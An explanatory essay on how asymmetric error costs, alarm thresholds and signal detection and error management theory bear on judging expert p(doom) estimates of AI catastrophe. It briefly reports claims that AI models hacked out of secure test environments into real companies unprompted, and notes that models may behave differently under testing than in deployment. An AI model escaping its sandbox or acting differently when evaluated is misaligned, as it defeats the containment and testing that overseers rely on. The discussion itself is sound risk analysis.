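# Asymmetric error costs and bias in expert estimates of AI risk

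## What it means for a risk estimate to be biased

A *risk estimate* is a stated probability that a specified harm occurs by a specified date, such as a 5% chance that a river floods a given street before 2040. AI researchers, forecasters and company heads have published estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence kills a large part or all of humanity. One person's estimate is informally called *p(doom)*, short for probability of doom, though people define doom differently. The published figures differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Ignoring a real catastrophe could be far worse than preparing for one that never comes, which is a good reason for caution but also a reason to suspect that cautious people overstate the odds. Much of judging an estimate is therefore distinguishing caution from overstatement.

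### The warnings of September 2026

These numbers reached a mass audience within a few days. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years in research at the leading AI companies OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that AI's own builders sincerely think it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". The post passed 150 million views, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", as quoted in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026). He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He called the risk from present models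 "low" and, as GDN Online noted, did not explain how a later system would kill everyone.

Other researchers backed the warning. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote in a thread, in a personal capacity, that more senior employees are more concerned. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", but he also said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, agreed with the second statement. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gave no figure but spoke of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers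 reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". President Trump spoke out against the growing calls for regulation, according to 董's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* ("Will AI really destroy humanity?"). The computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to build superintelligent AI.

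Critics also accused the companies of hyping their products. Axios pointed out in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Coxon replied that he had left two months before his shares would have vested and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. His reply doesn't cover Hubinger and Marks, who still worked there.

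Politicians started using the number immediately. Gaydio reported that in Britain, Darren Jones cited Hubinger's comments in a letter to Andy Burnham calling for a multinational treaty on AI.

### Two numbers for two events

A survey that summer produced a much lower figure. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), about AI-caused catastrophe. The median expert gave it a 2% chance by 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* counts an event as a catastrophe if it kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years.

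The 10% and 2% estimates answer different questions. Hubinger estimated the chance that every human being dies within the decade ending in September 2036, while the panel estimated the chance that more than a tenth of humanity dies by 2050. So neither the difference between the two figures nor their ratio measures how much Hubinger and the panel disagree.

The mismatch between the two questions probably makes the gap between Hubinger and the panel look smaller than it is. If AI killed everyone by 2036, it would also have killed more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2050. Anyone who gives the first event a 10% chance must therefore give the second at least 10%, and presumably more, because a catastrophe could stop short of extinction or happen later. So Hubinger's answer to the panel's question would be at least five times the median expert's. However, he is one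 person compared with a median, and half the panel answered 2% or higher.

The definition of the event can change an estimate more than any difference of opinion. When the institute asked the same panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median expert answered 62%. A separate study publicised by the University of Queensland (2026) defined "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. Its experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to reach that level if nobody acted to reduce them over the next five years. The headline "experts see a 10% chance of AI catastrophe" would fit this study and Hubinger's post equally well, even though the study's definition includes a large financial loss and the post is about human extinction.

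The event and date attached to a number also change as people repeat it. The Irish Times headline *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) made Hubinger's deadline six years earlier, perhaps by merging it with Coxon's "end of the decade". A 10% risk over ten years would come to a little over 4% by the end of 2030 if the danger stayed constant, and to less if the risk from present models is low. Hinton had earlier given a "10% to 20%" chance of AI taking over, and called it a "wild guess" in an interview that Fortune covered. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) gives the same range for human extinction within three decades. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) mistakenly reports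 this as a 25% chance of human extinction.

### Errors, biases and forecasters

Anyone who relies on an estimate can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is acting as if a danger were real when it is not, such as evacuating a town for a hurricane that stays at sea. A *miss* is failing to act when the danger is real, such as not evacuating a town that the hurricane then hits.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. A *belief bias* is a systematic departure of a probability from what the evidence supports, as when a forecaster keeps announcing 30% for the kind of day on which it rains 10% of the time. The departure has to be systematic because one dry day after a 30% forecast doesn't show that the forecast was wrong.

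A *response bias* is a tendency to act as if danger were present more or less often than it is, whatever the person believes. For example, a commuter might carry an umbrella every day while knowing that it rains on one day in ten. Häggström (2025) gives an example with higher stakes. A taxi driver proposes to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car, including two of the passenger's closest relatives. The passenger declines. If the passenger declined the same offer a hundred times, on average ninety-nine of the refusals would be false alarms, which would lose a little over eight hours in total, and one would save everyone in the car. This passenger sensibly acts as if the jump were always fatal while correctly believing that it is fatal one time in a hundred, so the response bias is extreme and the belief bias is zero.

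The passenger would have a belief bias if refusing felt so right that they came to think the risk of a crash was 30%. By contrast, a captain who correctly puts the chance of a dangerous storm at 20% but sails every time has an accurate belief and a response bias toward misses.

Most published estimates of AI risk come from domain experts and superforecasters. A *domain expert* is someone chosen for knowledge of the subject being forecast, whatever their forecasting record. Hubinger, for example, is a domain expert on alignment. A *superforecaster* is a generalist with a record of accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments, such as an accountant who has for years predicted elections and oil prices better than other competitors. A 2022 tournament on existential risks brought the two groups together. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* credits both with "distinctive claims to knowledge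 about humanity's future", though nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions.

### Why one outcome settles so little

The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford remarks that for the death of all humans this is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic". Even if somebody survived to check, the outcome alone would not show whether the estimated probability was right. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Maybe AI risk shouldn't affect your life plan all that much*, points out that the odds of extinction could be 99% and humanity could survive by luck, or they could be 0.01% and everyone could die anyway.

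A single result can be weak evidence about which forecaster is right. Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of human extinction by 2036 at 10%, another puts it at 2%, and a judge initially thinks each is equally likely to be right. If humanity is alive in 2036, the first forecaster will have given that outcome a probability of 90% and the second 98%. By Bayes' rule, the judge's confidence in the second forecaster should rise over those ten years from 50% to only 98/(98 + 90), or about 52%.

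Repetition would change this. Across fifty independent risks of the same size, the first forecaster expects five disasters and the second expects one. Seeing no disasters would be about seventy times more probable if the second were right. Weather forecasters can compare their forecasts with fifty outcomes every few months. People who forecast extinction will never have such a record, so anyone judging their estimates has to rely on indirect evidence.

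Part of that evidence is how the number was obtained. Hubinger gave his in a social media reply, while the panel answered a written question with a fixed threshold and date. This makes the panel's figure easier to interpret, though not necessarily more accurate. Axios suggests that inside a lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. A number used that way is closer to an expression of worry than to a measured probability. Formal procedures also have problems. Ezra Karger, who worked on the 2022 tournament, warned in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of this kind.

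The position of the person giving the estimate also matters, but it is hard to say in which direction to correct for it. 董 reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued that scientists in the labs often notice risks months before the public sees a model. But those scientists work for firms that are about to sell shares, and critics infer that insiders exaggerate. Coxon claimed the reverse, that executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press and admit their fear in private. Unless there is some way to decide between these accounts, the estimator's position is a reason to widen the range around 10%, but not to move it up or down.

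The same people's record on questions that have resolved is also evidence, but those questions are of a different kind. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but that nobody yet knows how much their performance drops on less traditional ones. The same doubt applies to human superforecasters. One partial remedy is to ask about a range of harms, from small to enormous, and score the forecasts of the smaller ones as they come due. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with AI forecasters, and Harford thinks the smaller losses may well carry information about the larger risks.

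Someone judging an estimate can also examine the reasons behind it without waiting until 2036. Marks pointed to AI models that had hacked out of secure test environments and into real companies without being asked. Aidan Gomez, who heads the AI company Cohere, blamed that summer's incidents on weak security around the test environments, not on any drive toward autonomy. Investigators can look into which explanation fits. Newport's claim that the labs cannot build superintelligence is also a forecast, and people will be able to test it against the models' progress long before they can test Hubinger's.

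A good part of the gap between the two camps seems to come from how fast they expect AI to progress. Murphy and colleagues found that most of their panel's forecasts fall far short of lab leaders' claims of imminent superintelligence. The panel's median estimate of the probability of catastrophe is roughly five times higher under rapid AI progress than under slow progress.

### Two questions to keep apart

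All of this evidence bears on whether the estimate is too high or too low. Whether to act on a given estimate is a separate question that also depends on how bad each kind of error would be, so someone with a lower estimate can favor stronger action than someone with a higher one. *AI might kill everyone*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the chance of that outcome at 1 or 2% and says that people should be doing a lot more about it whether the figure is 1% or 60%. Amodei, who gave a 25% chance of things going really badly, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* for limited rules until there is stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger".

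Confusing how likely a harm is with what to do about it leads to bad arguments on both sides. One is that a risk can be ignored because its probability is only 2%, when a low probability alone doesn't settle what to do. Another is that the risk must be high because the stakes are enormous, but the size of the stakes isn't evidence of how likely the harm is.

Someone judging a risk estimate can start by setting the alarm threshold, the probability above which acting has a lower expected loss than not acting. They can then separate cautious conduct from inflated belief, and ask whether the person believes the number they reported. Next, they can check the wording of the survey behind the figure and who answered it, and compare what domain experts and superforecasters say about the same event. They can also score any forecasts that have come due, and count how often past warnings were false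 alarms and how often real dangers went unheeded. They can then decide, though the estimates will most likely still differ.

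## Setting an alarm threshold from the costs of the two errors

Suppose a trucking company can pay a mechanic $100 to check a truck's brakes before a trip. If the brakes are faulty and nobody checks them, the truck crashes and the company loses $100,000. When the probability of a fault is p, skipping the check costs p × $100,000 on average, while the check always costs $100. The check is therefore cheaper whenever p is above 100/100,000, or 1 in 1,000, which is the company's *alarm threshold*.

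The same reasoning works for any precaution that costs K whether or not the danger is real and averts a loss L when it is. Acting costs K and not acting costs pL on average, so acting is better when

p > K/L

At a threshold of 1 in 1,000, almost every alarm is false. If the company checks 1,000 trucks that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault, the mechanic will on average find one fault and 999 trucks with sound brakes. The company spends $100,000 on checks and avoids one $100,000 crash, so it breaks even. If the chance of a fault is 1 in 500, the same 1,000 checks prevent two crashes on average and save the company $100,000 overall, even though 998 of them are false alarms. A mechanic rarely finding faults therefore doesn't by itself show that the checks are a mistake.

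Most precautions avert only part of the loss. If the mechanic catches just half of all faults, the check averts half the expected loss and the threshold doubles to 1 in 500. In general, a precaution that removes a fraction e of the loss is worth its cost when

p > K/(eL)

If a mechanic catches only one fault in ten, the threshold rises to a 1 in 100 chance that the brakes are faulty. A mechanic who catches fewer than one in 1,000 isn't worth paying even if the brakes are certain to be faulty. So two people can agree on how likely a danger is and how bad it would be, but still disagree about a precaution because one of them thinks it won't work.

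### Deciding from imperfect evidence

The company doesn't know p for each truck, but it might have some evidence, such as how loudly the brakes squeal. *Signal detection theory*, developed in the 1950s, describes how to make decisions from this kind of evidence. Faulty brakes squeal louder on average, but some good brakes squeal louder than some faulty ones. The standard version of the theory represents this as two bell curves of equal width along a scale of loudness, one for good brakes and one for faulty ones. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is d' (pronounced "d prime"). It measures *discrimination*, or how well the evidence separates real dangers from harmless cases. At d' = 0 the curves coincide, so the squeal is useless as evidence. At d' = 1 they overlap heavily, and at d' = 3 they overlap only a little.

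The company then has to pick a cutoff and check every truck that squeals louder. A lower cutoff catches more faults but also sends more fault-free trucks to the mechanic. Moving the cutoff doesn't change d', as Wixted (2026) illustrates in *Signal Detection Theory* with two people taking a memory test. They see a series of faces and say whether each was on a list they studied earlier. One person recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also 50% of the new ones. The second person gets fewer answers right overall, 74% against 84%, but both have a d' of 2, so their memories are equally good and the second person is just readier to answer "old". In the same way, an institution that raises many false alarms may be as good at telling danger from safety as one that raises few.

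The best cutoff depends on how common the danger is and on what each error costs. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives it from the *likelihood ratio*, which is how probable the observed evidence would be if the danger were real, divided by how probable it would be if the danger were absent. The company should check a truck when this ratio is above

(odds against a fault) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

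The cost of a miss here is the extra loss from not acting when the danger is real. Suppose 1 truck in 100 has faulty brakes, so the odds against a fault are 99 to 1, and a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a needless check. The cutoff is then 99 × 1/1,000, or 0.099. The company should skip the check only when the squeal is at least ten times as probable from sound brakes as from faulty ones, because even before anyone listens to a truck, its 1% chance of a fault is ten times the alarm threshold of 0.1%.

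On the loudness scale, this cutoff lies d'/2 + ln(0.099)/d' standard deviations above the centre of the curve for non-faulty brakes. It is 1.81 standard deviations below the centre at d' = 1 and 0.73 above it at d' = 3. The results for 100,000 trucks, of which 1,000 have faulty brakes, are as follows.

| | Weak evidence (d' = 1) | Strong evidence (d' = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound trucks checked, out of 99,000 | about 95,500 (96.5%) | about 23,100 (23%) |
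| Faulty trucks missed, out of 1,000 | 2 or 3 (0.25%) | about 12 (1.2%) |
| Share of all checks that find nothing | 99% | 96% |
| Total cost of errors, counted in needless checks | about 98,000 | about 34,600 |

When the evidence is weak, listening to the brakes barely helps the company. If it checked every truck, it would make 99,000 needless checks and miss no faulty trucks, and its errors would cost only 1% more than under the best rule it can follow. Strong evidence cuts the cost of errors by about two thirds, but 96% of the checks still find nothing because sound trucks are so much more common than faulty ones.

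The number of missed faults rises slightly in the second column because the cheapest rule allows a few more misses to avoid about 72,000 needless checks. The company could instead move the cutoff so that it misses only 0.25% of faults, as before, and the strong evidence would still reduce the share of sound trucks it checks from 96.5% to 43%. Better evidence can therefore cut false alarms without lowering safety, while moving the cutoff with the same evidence can only trade one kind of error for the other.

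Landy reports that when dangers are rare or one error is much worse than the other, people typically move their cutoff in the right direction but not as far as the theory recommends. The two considerations can also conflict. Bombs in luggage are very rare, so an airport screener has reason to demand strong evidence before searching a bag, but missing one could be disastrous, which is a reason to search even on weak evidence.

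The same mathematics applies to testing an AI model before release. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who initially thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and who counts an unsafe release as 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay. If the harm occurs at a rate of 1 in 100, the regulator needs at least 915 tests without a failure before approving the model. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the regulator needs 92,097, which is beyond existing practice. More tests only help, though, if the model behaves in them as it will in use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that testing may miss behaviour that appears under different deployment conditions. If a dangerous model and a harmless one behave identically in the laboratory, d' is zero however many tests the regulator runs there.

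### The smoke detector principle

Households put up with a smoke detector that goes off when someone burns toast, because one that missed a real fire could get them killed. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) uses this comparison to explain why pain, coughing, anxiety and other bodily defences so often seem excessive. Suppose an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and a lion attack would do harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. Nesse concludes that 99% of these flights will be false alarms and nonetheless normal. That share holds only for noises right at the threshold, because the animal also runs from loud roars, which are much more often real lions.

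Nesse's earlier paper, *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, uses a flight that costs 300 kilocalories and an attack that costs 300,000, which gives the same threshold of 1 in 1,000 as the truck example. In *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, Nesse recalls of this result, "I could not at first believe my calculations."

The earlier paper understates how useful better evidence is. In one of its examples, danger is present in 10% of cases, and doubling d' from 2 to 4 reduces the share of alarms that are false from 89% to 65%. The 65% figure implies that the animal responds to about 20% of harmless noises, down from 91%, but Nesse describes this as only a small improvement and states that the animal responds to them as often as before. The 2018 paper correctly states that more information allows fewer false alarms "without compromising safety".

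The principle covers a special case of signal detection theory, in which responding does little harm, failing to respond to a real danger does great harm, and nobody can be sure whether the danger is present. It explains only when to respond, but *error management theory* applies a related argument to beliefs, namely that natural selection favours biases toward the less harmful of two errors.

K/L doesn't account for people starting to ignore an alarm that sounds too often. Each additional false alarm then makes later true alarms less effective, which lowers e. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) addresses this problem in a system that warns of hidden road hazards from their sound. It sets a maximum false-alarm rate that people can tolerate, then catches as many hazards as possible within that limit, without assigning a cost to either error. Even a limit of 1% of time windows produced 58 false alarms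 per hour of safe driving, though this figure comes from only about six minutes of hazard-free recordings. Such a limit is useful when nobody can agree on L, but it doesn't account for how bad a miss would be.

### How well AI risk fits the rule

A smoke detector works well partly because its users know a lot about fires. Fires happen often, people know roughly how much damage they do, leaving the house takes little effort, and fire statistics don't depend on how frightened the householder is. An AI catastrophe differs on each of these points, some more than others.

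#### Repeated trials

The formula applies even to a single decision. A company with one truck and one trip to make would still lower its expected cost by checking the brakes if p were above 1 in 1,000. Repetition matters because it lets people find out whether they set the threshold correctly. Nesse describes animals adjusting theirs through experience: they calm down after repeated exposure to a harmless cue and become more easily frightened after a narrow escape. If humanity sets its threshold for extinction too high, nobody will be left to lower it. False alarms alone wouldn't show that the threshold was too low, because a correct one would probably produce only false alarms too. People can still learn from smaller AI incidents if the smaller dangers arise in a similar way to the larger ones.

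Repeated decisions can also change the rule itself. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, point out that the standard formula treats each decision as the only one. They modelled an animal that uses up one unit of food reserves at every step and gains two units if it forages. It starves if its reserves run out, dies if it forages while a predator is present, and reproduces if it reaches ten units. The standard theory implies that the animal should flee more readily when predators are more common. In the model it should flee less readily, because it loses reserves each time it flees and predators will be just as common at the next step. When the danger is likely to pass soon, the standard advice holds again.

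AI developers face a similar choice about whether to pause work after a warning sign. If researchers use the pause to make the technology safer, the danger is lower when work resumes. But a company that pauses alone might lose money and its lead over less careful rivals, and then face the same danger in a weaker position. In that case, K/L understates the downside of pausing unless K includes the weaker position as well as the cost of the pause.

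#### Known costs

Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) observe in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* that signal detection research typically ignores uncertainty about costs. Their example is a commuter who cycles to work and gets caught in the rain, which is a minor nuisance if light and much worse if heavy. When the possible losses are not too far apart, the commuter can use their average.

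For AI catastrophe, the possible values of L may be very far apart, and their average then depends almost entirely on the largest. Suppose a precaution costs 100 and two advisers disagree about the loss it would avert. One estimates 10,000, which gives a threshold of 1 in 100, and the other estimates 10 million, which gives 1 in 100,000. A decision-maker who thinks each is equally likely to be right will get an average loss of about 5 million and a threshold of about 1 in 50,000, so the first adviser's estimate barely affects the result. Reporting both thresholds would be more informative. If the probability of catastrophe is above 1 in 100, the precaution is worthwhile whichever adviser is right. If it lies between the two thresholds, the decision depends on which estimate of L is right.

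#### A cheap response

Whether this condition holds depends on the precaution. An extra week of safety tests might well be a small burden compared with a catastrophe. A worldwide halt to AI development, or a permanent ban on publishing AI models for anyone to download, would be a much larger burden than running from a noise. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a government owes the public a better explanation when a policy imposes a large burden, especially when it falls more on some people than on others. It gives restrictions on such open models as an example.

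Small costs can also add up. Many towns forbid parking next to fire hydrants, although Nesse estimates that the chance of a fire truck using a particular hydrant on a given day is less than 1 in 100,000. He suspects that decades of lost parking cost more than the rule saves, and suggests that towns might be safer if they put parking meters there and gave the money to the fire department. K for a law on AI therefore has to include every year the law stays in force, and p and L have to cover the same years.

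A precaution may also fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting too early can entrench ineffective interventions, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable. In the formula, an ineffective intervention has a small e. Suppose a measure costs a thousandth of the loss from a catastrophe. If it removes 10% of the danger, its threshold is 1%, so someone who puts the probability of that catastrophe at 2% and someone who puts it at 10% should both support the measure. If it removes only 2% of the danger, its threshold is 5%, and only the second person should support it. Evidence about whether the measure works could then do as much to resolve their disagreement as a better estimate of the risk.

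Governments and companies can take some precautions without taking all of them. Nesse makes a similar point about bodily defences that vary in strength. Coughing twice an hour may help a lot against a bronchial infection, while coughing four times an hour uses twice as much energy and probably doesn't help twice as much. Some defences become dangerous when they are too strong, as when a very high fever causes seizures. The same may be true of precautions against AI, so each additional step needs its own K and e. The first steps may be worthwhile even if catastrophe is very unlikely, and later ones only if its probability is high. Some steps need no alarm; *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that certain safeguards prevent hazardous actions without anyone first detecting a specific danger.

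#### An independent prior

The formula assumes that whoever estimates p ignores K and L. The threshold already accounts for both, so adjusting the estimate for them counts them twice. Imagine a mechanic who believes that a truck has a 1 in 2,000 chance of faulty brakes but reports 1 in 200 to be safe, because a crash would be so bad. This exceeds the company's threshold of 1 in 1,000, so it orders the check, paying $100 to avert an expected loss of $50.

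With brakes, the company could discover the exaggeration from its repair records. Estimates of asteroid risk also have a basis other than anyone's fears, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should occur. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of extinction by AI have neither a comparable set of past events nor a reliable theory behind them. It suggests that the forecasts therefore depend heavily on what forecasters believed before they joined the debate, and concludes that governments shouldn't base policy on these numbers.

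The unreliability of risk estimates is a strong objection to a policy that makes sense at 10% but not at 2%. It is a weaker objection to a cheap precaution with a threshold of 1 in 10,000, because an estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred and still be on the same side of the threshold. Decision-makers who distrust an estimate can also openly allow for its unreliability when they set the threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set its thresholds conservatively because reliable risk estimates were missing. This approach only works if the forecasters haven't already added a safety margin.

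#### When the loss has no limit

The threshold K/L falls as L grows. *Removable Defects* (2026) applies the rule to automated systems that must decide when to escalate a task instead of acting, and describes the detector sliding "toward paranoia" as the stakes rise. If L is infinite, perhaps because someone counts every person who might ever live and sets no limit on their number, the threshold is zero. Any precaution with a finite cost is then worthwhile if it has any chance of helping.

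When L is infinite, the rule is useless because it approves precautions that contradict each other. Stopping AI development might prevent AI from killing everyone, while speeding it up might give humanity the means to stop an asteroid or pandemic that would. Each has a threshold of zero and some chance of working, so the rule approves both, but nobody can do both. Nesse called the smoke detector principle a biological version of Pascal's Wager, the argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God even if God's existence is improbable. But the animal in Nesse's example stood to lose 1,000 times as much by staying as by running away, not infinitely more, so it could ignore some noises. Very small probabilities of vast losses raise further problems even when L is finite. At the least, anyone who wants a usable threshold has to put a finite number on L and defend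 it, because multiplying L by a thousand divides the threshold by a thousand.

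## Whether over-detecting danger means holding false beliefs

The animal in Nesse's example runs from noises that probably aren't lions. It might wrongly believe each time that a lion is there, or it might judge the odds correctly and run anyway. Its behavior looks the same in either case. The difference matters for AI risk because a researcher who states a probability is supposed to be reporting a belief. If caution works by distorting beliefs, cautious people's estimates will tend to be too high.

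### Error management theory

The psychologists Haselton and Buss (2000) proposed in *Error Management Theory* that evolution has biased some human judgments. If one of two errors harmed people's ancestors more than the other, generation after generation, natural selection should have left people with a tendency to make the less harmful error.

Their own examples come from courtship. They argued that an ancestral woman usually lost more by trusting a man who then abandoned her with a child than by doubting a man who meant to stay, so women should tend to underestimate men's commitment. In their first study, 217 undergraduates rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that men avoid commitment. Women averaged 4.52 and men 3.96, and a second study found the same bias. But nobody can measure a man's intentions directly, so a gap between the sexes doesn't by itself show which of them is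 wrong.

Sound is a clearer example because a loudspeaker has a definite position. *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) describes experiments in which loudspeakers moved along cables. Listeners judged a sound that grew louder, as approaching sounds do, to be closer than a fading sound at the same distance. A listener who prepares too late for an approaching object could be hit, whereas preparing too early wastes a moment.

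Haselton and Nettle also give a mathematical model of a walker who sees something long and thin on the ground. If mistaking a snake for a stick is 50 times as bad as the opposite mistake, the walker should step aside even when a snake is only 2% likely. Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true", so they would say that a walker who steps aside has adopted the belief that there is a snake. By this definition, a person can believe there is a snake while correctly thinking the object is 98% likely to be a stick.

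### Why cautious behaviour is weak evidence of a false belief

McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, object to that definition. They distinguish biased behaviour (roughly, a response bias) from biased belief, and argue that the theory's supporters often take evidence of biased behaviour as evidence of biased belief.

Their argument starts with someone whose beliefs are accurate, like the taxi passenger who refuses to jump the bridge. In their example, a man in a bar knows that 2% of the women there would welcome his approach, and a 1% chance would be enough for him to try. He will therefore approach every woman and look absurdly overconfident.

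The same behaviour can also have several causes. The man might approach more women because he thinks they are more likely to be interested, because he now sees a missed chance as a greater loss, or because he is surer that rejection is harmless in this bar. He could even think the women are less likely to be interested and still approach more of them, if the other changes were large enough, so an observer can't work out what he believes just by counting his approaches.

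McKay and Efferson then ask why evolution would produce false beliefs when accurate ones can support the same caution. If a rock will arrive in three seconds and ducking takes one, a person who knows this can start ducking after one second and have a second to spare. Someone who wrongly expects the rock in two seconds, and ducks at the last moment, will start at the same time. The false belief has no advantage over an accurate belief combined with a safety margin.

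A biased belief could have an advantage if people couldn't form accurate ones, perhaps because the brain tissue needed would use too much energy. People would then misjudge when the rock would arrive, and those who expected it too early would survive more often than those who expected it too late. McKay and Efferson think the theory needs this assumption and point out that Haselton and Nettle never mention it.

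McKay and Efferson also describe what would count as evidence of a distorted belief. In an experiment by Wilke and Barrett, participants guessed whether the next item in a random sequence would be a hit, such as a piece of fruit, or a miss. They kept guessing as if hits and misses came in streaks. Unequal costs can't explain this, because both errors cost the same. But every way of guessing did equally well, so participants lost nothing by betting on streaks they may not have believed in. McKay and Efferson suggest flipping two coins in turn, one weighted toward heads and the other toward tails. Streaks would then be rarer than with fair coins, and people who kept betting on them would lose money, so their bets would be much better evidence of a false belief.

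### An experiment with unequal costs

McKay and Efferson later ran an experiment on this question with the economist Ernst Fehr. The experiment, reported in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (2020), involved 670 people at the University of Zurich in sessions of about 34. In each session, one person rolled a die out of sight to set a hidden state. A 1 or 2 made the state red and any other number made it blue, so everyone knew that red had a probability of one third. Each of the others then received a private hint that matched the true colour 60% of the time, and guessed the colour.

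In some sessions, both errors cost the same because participants earned 3 Swiss francs for a correct guess and lost 3 for a wrong one, whatever the colour. In others, the stakes rose to 6 francs when the state was red. In those sessions, wrongly guessing blue left a participant 12 francs worse off than guessing correctly, while wrongly guessing red left them only 6 francs worse off.

Participants guessed red 16.9% of the time when both errors cost the same and 58.8% of the time when missing red cost twice as much. Accurate beliefs would produce a large part of this change. By Bayes' rule, a red hint raises the probability of red from 33% to 43%, and a blue hint lowers it to 25%. With equal costs, a participant who wants to earn as much as possible should guess red only if its probability is above 50%, so they should never guess red after either hint. When missing red costs twice as much,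 the threshold falls to 33%, so the participant should guess red after every red hint, or about 47% of the time, even though their belief after a red hint is still 43%.

Participants guessed red more often than this in both conditions. Distorted beliefs could explain the excess, but so could careless guesses, a particular dislike of losing 6 francs, or imitation. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the researchers didn't ask participants how probable they thought red was.

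Efferson and colleagues tried to trigger a distorted belief and see whether it changed participants' guesses. Some psychologists think that people evolved to suspect hidden agents behind events because overlooking an enemy was worse than imagining one. In half of the conditions, the instructions therefore described the results in the red state as the work of someone who would "reward" or "punish" the participant, instead of saying that income would rise or fall. The payments were the same under both descriptions. The wording had no detectable effect on the guesses, though the researchers acknowledge that it may have failed to trigger a bias that people do have.

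In some sessions, participants could also see earlier guesses. This barely changed how often they guessed red overall, but when the costs were unequal, it made guesses more alike within groups and more different between them. A community of AI researchers could likewise settle on a high or low estimate by following one another, without any evolved distortion.

### Why a limited mind might need a bias

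McKay and Efferson left open what might stop people from forming accurate beliefs. *The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) suggests several possibilities. People often can't keep track of how likely and how harmful each error is, and working out the best response could take too long when a predator is close. A bias might also have evolved more easily from the brains animals already had, even if a better solution existed. Selection can only favour changes that help at each step, so it can't make a species worse off for many generations to reach a better design.

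Overconfidence is one example. In a model by Johnson and Fowler, individuals compete for a resource without knowing exactly how strong their rivals are. In one version, overconfidence spreads when the resource is worth more than one and a half times the cost of a fight. The overconfident competitors do as well as fully informed ones who deliberately take more risks, while needing much less information.

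The psychologist Robert Kurzban doubted that minds usually manage errors this way. His *Mice Managing Mistakes* (2012) compares two mice that see cheese on the far side of a trench. One estimates its chance of clearing the trench and weighs the cheese against a fall. The other changes its estimate of success to suit the stakes, then jumps if the result is above 50%. Both can make the same choice, but the second mouse has a false belief that it may also use in other decisions.

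Suppose two mice each have a 60% chance of clearing a trench, but the cheese on the other side is too small to justify the jump. The first mouse stays put and still estimates its chance at 60%. The second lowers its estimate to 40% and stays put too. Then a cat appears, and the only other escape route works half the time. The first mouse correctly jumps, while the second takes the worse route.

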